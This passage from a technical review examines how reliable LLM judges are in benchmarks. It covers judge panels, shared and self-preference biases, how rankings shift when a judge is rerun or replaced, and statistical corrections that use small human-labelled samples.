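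where $b_j$ is the individual bias of judge $j$ towards the model in question. Adding judges shrinks the second term if their biases differ in direction or affect different models. The first term stays the same size for any number of judges.

The median removes a single judge's favouritism completely when the other two agree, and most of it when they nearly agree. It does not remove the shared preference, which is also harder to notice because the judges in the third row agree perfectly.

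A panel can introduce its own unfairness. If three judges from different developers each add 6 points to their own developer's model, each of those models gains 2 points in the mean. The three stay in the right order among themselves, but a model from a fourth developer gains nothing, which puts it at a 2-point disadvantage to each of them.

Verga and colleagues found direct evidence that panels reduce the bias of individual judges. They compared the accuracy that judges reported for each candidate model with the accuracy that people reported. On HotpotQA, the differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2.2 with the panel. On another dataset, each model that served as a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did. These results concern each model's overall score, so they bear on rankings more directly than accuracy on single items does.

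### Three judges and three linguists

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) make the most detailed recent case for a panel in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of 30 languages. In its translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back again, and the judges score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The judges are three small models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. To test them, three professional linguists scored 300 of the results under the same rubric without seeing the judges' scores.

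A single judge's ratings correlated with a single linguist's at about 0.65 on average. The mean rating of the three judges correlated with that of the three linguists at 0.78, higher than the 0.71 between two linguists. Burkert and colleagues conclude that averaging cancels the noise of individual raters and makes the panel of judges a reliable substitute for the linguists' consensus.

Averaging did help, but the linguists' side of the comparison accounts for more of the increase than the judges' side. A standard formula predicts the correlation between two averages from the correlations between single raters:

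$$r_{\text{means}} = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}{k}\cdot\dfrac{1+(m-1)\,r_{HH}}{m}}}$$

Here $r_{JH}$ is the correlation between one judge and one person (0.65), $r_{JJ}$ between two judges (0.83) and $r_{HH}$ between two people (0.71), with $k$ judges and $m$ people. For three judges and three people, the formula gives 0.77, close to the observed 0.78. For one judge against the mean of three linguists, it gives 0.72. The two extra judges therefore raise the correlation by about 0.05, and an unlimited number of similar judges would add only about 0.02 more.

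The judges also marked 0.21 points lower than the linguists, a shared bias that averaging did not remove. Burkert and colleagues note that a constant offset leaves the ranking of models unchanged, but their published comparison does not show whether the offset was the same for every model. It did vary by language, with the judges about 0.3 points stricter than the linguists for well-resourced and medium-resourced languages but no stricter for languages with little online text. The judges' scores therefore show a smaller gap between well-resourced languages and those with little online text than the linguists' scores would have. The medical panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* was also consistently stricter than its human experts.

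Individual judges' biases had little effect on the panel's mean score. The researchers compared each judge's mark for a model from its own developer with the other two judges' marks for the same answer. Judges scored their own developer's models 0.025 points higher on average, mostly because of the Google judge, and averaging the three marks reduced this to about 0.008 points. By comparison, the best and worst models on the benchmark's harder half are about 1.7 points apart on the same scale.

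### Modelling the shared errors

Some researchers try to subtract shared bias with a statistical model. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat a judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once. With one such influence, the idea is roughly

$$\text{score}_j = a_j\,Q + b_j\,C + \text{noise}_j$$

$Q$ is the answer's quality, $C$ is a confounder such as the answer's length, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are how strongly each affects judge $j$. The software uses only the scores. It finds which judges' scores rise and fall together, separates links between a few judges from influences shared by many, and treats the strongest shared influence as quality. It then weights the judges by how closely their scores follow that influence.

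With between 11 and 20 small open models as judges, one version of the method had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with the plain mean on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%, and over all six it averaged 17%. One of the two versions came first on five of six datasets with two-way labels, but choosing the wrong version could give worse results than a majority vote. On SHP, a set of human preferences between forum replies, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

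The method works only if the confounder affects some judges more than others. If all three judges add the same 3 points for long answers, as in the earlier table, their scores can't be used to separate length from quality. The method also assumes that quality is the strongest common influence on the scores, which can be false when every answer in a benchmark is competent but lengths vary widely. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-marked answers to identify the right influence when there is doubt.

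Another approach is to pair biases that point in opposite directions. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this for position bias, which an experimenter can reverse by swapping the answers. Let $\theta$ be the judge's real preference for answer A and $\beta$ its preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when A comes second. Averaging the two cancels the bias, and their difference, $4\beta$, measures it. If a judge would choose A 80% of the time in first place and 60% in second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to choosing A 71% of the time without position bias. A real judge gives only one verdict in each order, so the software has to estimate $\beta$ from many items.

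The full model also estimates how each human rater tends to err, and combines people's labels with the judge's. On a set of news summaries, it predicted the labels of experts it had not seen with 65.3% accuracy, compared with 59.5% from the judge's verdicts without the other people's labels. For crowd workers, its accuracy was 42.3% with the judge's verdicts and 68.9% without them. The experts and the crowd apparently valued different things in a summary, and the judge's verdicts were closer to the experts' labels.

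Zhang and colleagues model position as the judge's only bias. No simple swap reverses a preference for long answers or confident prose, but a panel can have a similar effect if some members have the opposite preference. Three of the five judges that Soumik tested favoured longer answers and two favoured shorter ones, so a mixed panel would cancel part of the length bias. To choose such a panel, a team first has to measure the judges' biases on material like its own.

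### What agreement among judges shows

When judges disagree about an item that has one right verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove them right, because they may share a mistake. The judges in Chang and colleagues' investment benchmark, for example, agreed well but shared a bias against short answers.

Agreement between judges is still some evidence that their answer is correct. On the MNLI items in Kohli's experiment, the panel was wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine judges gave the same answer and 36.9% of the time when they did not. But independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

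This affects which items a team should have people label. On MNLI, having people check only the 681 items on which the judges disagreed would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. It would have missed the 29 errors on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Adding similar judges would be unlikely to expose these errors, so a human check also needs a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

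## Replacing the judge: whether a ranking can be reproduced

Suppose a team reports that Alder beats Birch on its benchmark, and someone else wants to reproduce the result. That can mean three things:

- the same judge, run again on the same answers, gives the same numbers;
- another judge, given the same answers, puts the models in the same order;
- people who compare the answers also conclude that Alder is better.

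A result can pass the first two tests and fail the third, comparison with human judgments, because a judge can be consistent but wrong and two judges can share a bias. Teams skip the third test most often because it is the only one that needs human labels.

### The same judge, run again

The usual way to make scores repeatable is to fix the judge's version and set the temperature to 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge scored the same set of stored answers, from ten models, ten times. On Arena-Hard, the average chance that two runs gave different verdicts on an item was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have returned some saved replies instead of running the judge again.

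Averaging removed most of this noise. No model switched between winning and losing against the baseline, and Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in every run. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs because several models had nearly equal scores. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the judge, so a rerun typically reversed no more than about two of the 45 pairs of models. The two runs that agreed least, both from the noisiest judge, had a tau of 0.69, or about seven reversed pairs.

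### Another judge, the same answers

Changing the judge usually reversed more pairs than rerunning the same judge. The table shows Ayyagari's taus between judges, with the approximate number of reversed pairs in brackets. Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval.

| Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 (3) | 0.87 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 (8) | 0.96 (1) |
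| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 (13) | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 (5) | 0.91 (2) |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 (10) | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 (5) | – |

A judge's developer is a poor predictor of which other judges it will agree with. On Arena-Hard, Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's than to either Sonnet model's. Some of the disagreement on this benchmark may come from unfinished answers, because a length limit cut off the longer ones and judges may differ in how much they penalise incomplete answers.

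Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. This drop overstates the effect of changing judges, since more runs give more chances to fail. One of the four lost orderings failed in only one run, with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. In the other three, the judges disagreed about the winner. For example, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher.

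Changing the judge affected the scores much more than the ranking. On MT-Bench, the same answers averaged 9.58 out of 10 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern after changing the judge on a benchmark of office tasks. The paper tested 32 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model use files and tools. Stronger judges generally gave lower marks than weaker ones. Capable judges kept the best systems near the top and the worst near the bottom, but the order in the middle changed from judge to judge, especially for slides, spreadsheets and other work that the judges viewed as images. The paper therefore advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

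A comparison with human scores shows that two judges can agree closely with each other without agreeing with people. On visual work, scores from GPT-5.4 and the main judge, Sonnet 4.6, had a correlation of 0.87. But when people scored 24 pieces of visual work, Sonnet's scores had a correlation of −0.26 with theirs. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly −0.6 to 0.2, but it still rules out close agreement. On 24 pieces of text, Sonnet's correlation with people was 0.79.

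Other benchmarks have kept their order better. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, changed its judge from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 Sol and rescored the answers of 11 models. The main ranking changed less than the scores did. Both times, the same keyword check marked the questions that had no answer, which probably helped keep the ranking stable. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research reports, Anthropic found that changing the judge moved scores by 10 to 25 points but preserved the order, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. The site's own DRACO table includes scores from three different judges, so a 10-point gap between two of its rows may come entirely from the difference in judges.

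### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

None of these comparisons shows which judge's ranking people would endorse. Han and Kim tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, prompt, sample and analysis code before collecting the verdicts they would analyse.

The study used 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena in which a visitor had chosen one of two replies. The replies came from nine systems, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Five judges from three companies compared the replies in every battle in both orders, and a battle counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

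The plan included a sixth judge, a freely downloadable model from a fourth organisation. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges, because they had not opened an account to host it. The reason they give is practical, but dropping a judge after seeing some of the results weakens the protection that preregistration offers.

They expected low agreement on single verdicts (a median kappa below 0.6) and good rankings (a median tau above 0.8), as *JuStRank* and similar studies had suggested. Agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the rankings were worse than expected, with a median tau of 0.67. The last column of the table gives the share of about 500 battles on which a judge reached the same result three times.

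| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs, out of 36 | Same result three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 80.7% |

The kappas understate agreement because the sample contains no human ties, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. Based on the kappas, when the judges named a winner, they chose the visitor's favourite between about 54% (Luna) and 70% (Flash-Lite) of the time.

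A judge's repeatability was a poor indicator of whether its ranking matched the human one. Luna repeated itself almost as often as Sonnet but reversed more than twice as many pairs.

**Requiring a second judge to agree**  
Han and Kim then looked at the 23 pairs of systems where human votes gave a statistically clear winner. Coverage is the share of these pairs on which a judge also found a clear winner, and precision is the share of those winners that matched the human choice.

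| Source of the conclusion | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite concur | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Haiku and Luna concur | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna concur | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 |
| Sonnet | 19 of 23 | 17 of 19 |
| Opus | 17 of 23 | 15 of 17 |
| Majority of all five | 21 of 23 | 20 of 21 |

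Requiring a second judge to agree raised the average precision of the three cheap judges from different companies from 0.80 to 0.90, as Han and Kim had predicted. All of the gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other did not raise the precision of either, because both were wrong about the same pair.

Without human votes, a user can see only whether the judges agree. A match between Haiku and Luna looks the same as one between Haiku and Flash-Lite, although Luna on its own was right only half the time. Frequent disagreement shows that something is wrong with at least one of the judges, but not which one. With a third judge, Luna would have been the one that disagreed with the others here, but the judge that disagrees can also be the only one that people would agree with.

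Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles to find the smallest size at which the verdicts picked the system that human voters preferred at least 95% of the time. The human votes needed 25 battles for 15 of the 23 pairs and more for the other eight. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 for 22 pairs but did not reach 95% on the remaining pair at any sample size. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples. If a judge tends to favour the wrong system, collecting more verdicts makes the wrong result more likely.

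**Preferences by developer.** Judges' preferences for particular developers' systems explain much of this. The next table shows how many percentage points more credit each judge gave a developer's systems than the voters did, in battles where only one of the two systems came from that developer.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
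| Sonnet | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's systems, Haiku marked its own down, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

Haiku and Flash-Lite have almost the same preferences, which happen to agree with the human ranking. The voters' top four systems came from Google and OpenAI and their bottom three from Anthropic. A judge that raises scores at the top and lowers them at the bottom exaggerates the gaps without changing the order. Luna's preference raises the scores of the bottom three, which probably accounts for many of its 15 reversed pairs. If voters had preferred the Anthropic systems, the same preferences might have given Haiku and Flash-Lite much lower taus.

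Han and Kim suggest that these two judges' verdicts are less noisy than single votes, which may explain why so few were needed. Exaggerated gaps between systems may also explain it. Suppose voters choose a system in 60% of battles and a judge chooses it in 75%. Most of a sample of 25 battles would then favor that system about 85% of the time with the voters and over 99% of the time with the judge.

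The study compared only nine systems, which limits what it can show. For every judge, the observed tau was within the range that random errors at the same rate would produce, so tau alone cannot establish a systematic bias. The table of preferences is better evidence of bias. The human ranking is also uncertain, because ten of the 33 pairs had no clear human winner, and some of the reversed pairs may be among them. The gain from a second judge depends entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off and might do better with it on.

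Each battle also has only one vote. The three cheap judges all disagreed with the vote in 15.8% of the battles where each named a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Shared bias could cause this, but so could visitors voting for the worse reply. Such votes average out when whole systems are compared, and in those comparisons the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

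The votes record what visitors liked. Haiku and Flash-Lite match visitors' taste more closely than Opus and Sonnet do, but this does not make them more accurate. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though this cannot be tested with the data. The cheap judges are the better choice for predicting Chatbot Arena rankings, but these results are little help in deciding which judge to trust on medical advice.

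### Newer and larger judges

Teams often replace a judge because a newer or larger model is available. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether this improves accuracy by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Below are some results for the smallest and largest Qwen judges and for the best judge on each test set.

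| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

They then tested each step from one model to the next on the three sets of answer pairs, 18 steps in all. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two gains remained statistically significant, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and by a smaller amount on Chatbot Arena votes. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points on these sets. The sets are too small to exclude gains of a point or two, so newer releases may still help, but a team cannot rely on them to improve accuracy.

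Yang, Hou and Yang call the resulting problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". If Birch's score rises from 61 to 66 when the judge changes, the new judge may be giving credit for good answers that the old one missed. It may also favour Birch's style, be more accurate on the kind of item where Birch is strong, or write replies that the software parses differently. The two judges' accuracy figures do not show which explanation is right.

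In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models mark the same research proposals to see what changed between versions. The table covers 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Change of version | Average mark, in standard deviations | Tau between versions | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
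| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from 0 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Part of the turnover is noise, because each proposal got only one mark. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, compared with rerunning the same version.

The averages don't show what happened to the two other models. The new Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so the changes nearly cancelled. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that no single conversion could link the two versions, but a stretched scale would also produce it, and a conversion can undo stretching. The low tau is stronger evidence because two runs of one version agreed much better, which shows that many proposals did change places in the ranking.

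The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so the problem was in converting the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in marks, and the problem did not appear on code reviews. Someone who looked only at the average mark would have concluded that the new version was slightly more lenient.

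### When a company withdraws a judge

Most benchmarks reach a commercial judge through its company's servers. If the name in the benchmark's code refers to whichever version is current, rather than to one dated version, the judge can change while the code stays the same. Once the company withdraws a version, requests for it fail, so nobody can use that judge to score a new model or check an old score. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an earlier Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the earlier version during the study. According to Steel.dev, DRACO's original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is also no longer available.

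DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks for AI agents, adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge in July 2025. On 24 April 2026 its maintainers announced a change of judge because Google planned to retire the model on 17 June. They tested three possible replacements on 200 reports that people had already scored. On an overall measure of agreement with people, GPT-5.5 scored 71.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 70.1, compared with 68.8 for agreement between people. The maintainers chose GPT-5.5, though the reports covered only 50 tasks and its 1.2-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be due to chance.

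On 11 May they announced what would happen to the scores:

- Until the end of May, they would accept scores from either judge but show them on two separate leaderboards.
- They would rescore the systems from the original paper with GPT-5.5 and move them to the new leaderboard.
- Other teams would have to submit their systems again to keep a place.
- From 1 June, they would maintain only the GPT-5.5 leaderboard.

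Keeping the leaderboards apart was right, because it prevented anyone from comparing a Gemini score with a GPT-5.5 score. However, the current comparison omits any system that its developers did not resubmit. On the same day, the maintainers also changed how the software cleans long reports before judging, so if a system's score changes, its developers cannot tell whether the judge or the cleaning caused it. A new judge could also easily reverse the order of close rivals, such as the three search-equipped models that scored 40.67, 40.22 and 40.18 in the project's original results.

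### Keeping old scores usable

**Pinned versions.** A team can request a dated version of a commercial judge and record it with the prompt and settings. This prevents unannounced changes to the judge, though Ayyagari's reruns show that some verdicts will still vary. It works only while the company offers that version, so it suits a comparison that will be finished within months better than a leaderboard that should last for years.

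**Open-weight judges.** If the judge's weights are free to download, anyone can keep a copy and run it after its developer stops supporting it. Zhang and Yang identified each open model by the exact revision of its files and published the random seeds for every call. However, someone has to provide the hardware or pay a host, and Han and Kim lost their only open judge for this reason. The judge will also become outdated. Keeping a weak judge indefinitely makes its scores repeatable but not necessarily correct, and it gives model developers more time to learn what the judge scores highly.

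**Stored answers and verdicts.** Published verdicts let others recalculate the ranking and look for biases, even if the judge no longer exists. Han and Kim published all of theirs for this reason. A new judge needs the models' answers and the exact prompts to rescore the models, so a benchmark should store those too. This is often the cheapest protection. Han and Kim's judging cost about 157 dollars, while generating new answers from nine older systems may be impossible because companies also withdraw the systems being tested. Confidentiality can prevent a benchmark from sharing this material, however. Zhong and colleagues built their tasks from a company's internal records and cannot release the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with another judge.

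**Rescoring a fixed set.** A team that has stored the models' old answers can have the new judge score some of them and use the differences to convert between the two scales. Suppose the old judge gave Alder 72 and Birch 64, and the new one gives them 60 and 52. Both fell by 12 points, so a new model, Dogwood, that gets 75 from the new judge would get about 87 on the old scale. But if the new judge gives Alder 60 and Birch 56, the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 4. A straight-line conversion based on these two models then gives Dogwood 102 on the old scale, which stops at 100. The conversion fails because Dogwood scores far higher than the two models it was based on.

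Zhang and Yang ran into the same problem. A conversion based on 24 proposals failed for Gemma, partly because the old version had given nearly all of them similar marks. For both Gemma and Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual marks had changed. Conversion can correct the average mark, but it can't restore the original order of answers whose ranking has changed.

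They therefore propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version of the judge. The team scores a fixed set of good, flawed and ordinary answers with both versions, and repeats some of the scoring to measure the noise. If the new judge gives more than half of the answers the same mark or barely separates good from flawed ones, the team should not use it. If the order has changed by more than the noise, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. It should convert the scores only if the scale has moved but the order has not.

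The thresholds are provisional, and a small set can understate the change. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the 48 test proposals but 0.73 stricter on the larger collection. The two versions placed 12.5% of proposals in the small set on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% in the larger collection. Conversion reduced disagreement in the larger collection to 19%.

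A fixed set can also expose changes that a company does not announce. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. If a candidate model's scores fall but the judge's scores on the fixed set stay the same, the model has probably become worse. If the scores on the fixed set also move, the judge has changed. The human labels also show whether the judge now agrees with people more or less than before, which comparing the old and new judges with each other cannot show.

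The safest course for a leaderboard is to rescore every stored answer with the new judge and publish both rankings. This avoids converting scores between judges and shows which pairs of models changed places. If Alder and Birch swap, the new judge has not reproduced the old result, and only human labels can show which ranking to believe.

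## Using a small human-labelled sample to correct the score

A team that has people label a few hundred answers can report how often the judge agreed with those labels and leave the benchmark scores unchanged. It can also use the labels to estimate how far off each score is, then correct the score and widen its margin of error. Fiedler (2026) says in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reporting raw judge scores without a correction or confidence interval has become common.

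Correcting the score requires separate counts of the good answers the judge failed and the bad answers it passed, because an agreement rate does not show which error is more common.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from a test that makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a solution in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. They turn the formula for a model's expected score around and solve it for the true pass rate:

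$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers the judge passed, $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, and $c$ is its specificity. The human-labelled sample provides estimates of $s$ and $c$.

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 of Alder's answers and passes 66% of them. People have also identified 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The judge passed 90 of the correct ones and failed 70 of the incorrect ones, so $s$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.7. The estimate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

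The approximate 95% interval is

$$t \pm \frac{1.96}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{t^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled incorrect and correct answers. The first term under the root covers the luck of which items are in the benchmark. The other two cover the uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity. In the example the terms are 0.000022, 0.000336 and 0.000324, and the margin is ±8.5 points. The usual interval for the raw score contains only the first term and isn't divided by 0.6, so its margin is ±0.9. That interval, 65.1% to 66.9%, is narrow and does not contain the estimate of 60%.

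Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Judging a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only from ±8.5 to ±8.4 percentage points. The full formula that Lee and colleagues recommend also adds a few artificial observations to each count, which makes the interval more reliable when samples are small. Here it gives an interval of 51.6% to 69.1%.

In their simulations with a judge like this one, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The raw interval almost never did, except at a few pass rates where the two kinds of error cancelled. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. It removed nearly all of the average bias in the win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar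 quality.

If the team had ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers from Alder, the margin would have been ±6.8 points, narrower than the corrected score's ±8.5. This is because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, not to measure the model directly. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is more precise for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

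### The gap between two models

Suppose the same judge passes 63% of Birch's 10,000 answers. If its error rates are the same for both models, the corrected gap is

$$t_A - t_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.66 - 0.63}{0.6} = 0.05$$

The margin on this gap is about ±2.4 points, assuming the two models' results are independent. It is much narrower than the ±8.5 on Alder's own score because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both scores in almost the same way, so most of the error cancels in the difference. With 200 labels in total, the team can conclude that Alder is better.

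That conclusion depends on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the judge fails 77.5% of Birch's wrong answers instead of 70%, the two models are level. At 80%, Birch's true pass rate is 61.4% and Birch is the better model. The labelled sample can't rule this out unless it includes enough of Birch's answers.

If the team labels 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each model and estimates the rates separately, the gap is still 5 points but the margin is now ±12.2. Reducing it to ±5 would take about 720 answers of each kind per model, or nearly 2,900 labels in total. The team could get the same margin with about 1,500 labels by labelling randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge.

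Fiedler tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so the true gap was known. The judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one whose answers had not been labelled yet. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses prediction-powered inference, explained below.

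| Subject | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, the shared correction put Qwen, the weaker model, far ahead of Gemma, with an interval from −49 to −19 points for Gemma's score minus Qwen's. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma with Qwen's rates gave it 24% when its true score was 77%. Correcting each model with its own rates avoided a confident mistake, but the interval in biology ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

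The general formula shows why the damage was so large. If the judge's real rates for a model are $s'$ and $c'$, and the team uses $s$ and $c$ from another model, the error in the corrected score is

$$\frac{t\,(s'-s) - (1-t)(c'-c)}{s+c-1}$$

A small denominator magnifies any mismatch in the numerator. For Qwen in biology, the denominator was 0.38, so each point of mismatch became 2.6 points in the score.

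Fiedler recommends comparing $s+c-1$, known as Youden's J, between the two models before sharing a correction. A clear difference is a good reason not to share one, but similar values are only weak evidence that sharing is safe. For example, if the judge is more lenient with one model, its sensitivity might be 5 points higher for that model and its specificity 5 points lower. Youden's J is then the same for both models, but both differences raise the lenient-judged model's score. With $s+c-1$ at 0.6, the shared correction overstates that score by 8.3 points.

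The engineering results are close to this case. Youden's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but the judge marked 80% of Qwen's wrong answers as wrong and only 64% of Gemma's. The shared correction increased a 1-point lead to 21 points. In maths, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but the interval for the difference in sensitivity did not. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer, although a small sample can still miss a difference that matters when two models have similar scores.

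### Adding the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels to learn about the judge and the model at once. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat t = \bar j_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar h_{\text{labelled}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

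If the judge passes 66% of all Alder's answers, and on a random sample of 200 people pass 120 (60%) and the judge passes 132 (66%), the difference is −6 points. Adding this to the judge's overall 66% gives an estimate of 60%. The method does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it works for marks out of ten as well as for pass/fail verdicts.

It saves labels when the difference between person and judge varies less from answer to answer than the human marks do. In the example the variances are 0.176 and 0.24, so it helps. With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity 0.6, the variance of the difference would be 0.34, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. A later version, called PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

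$$\hat t = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

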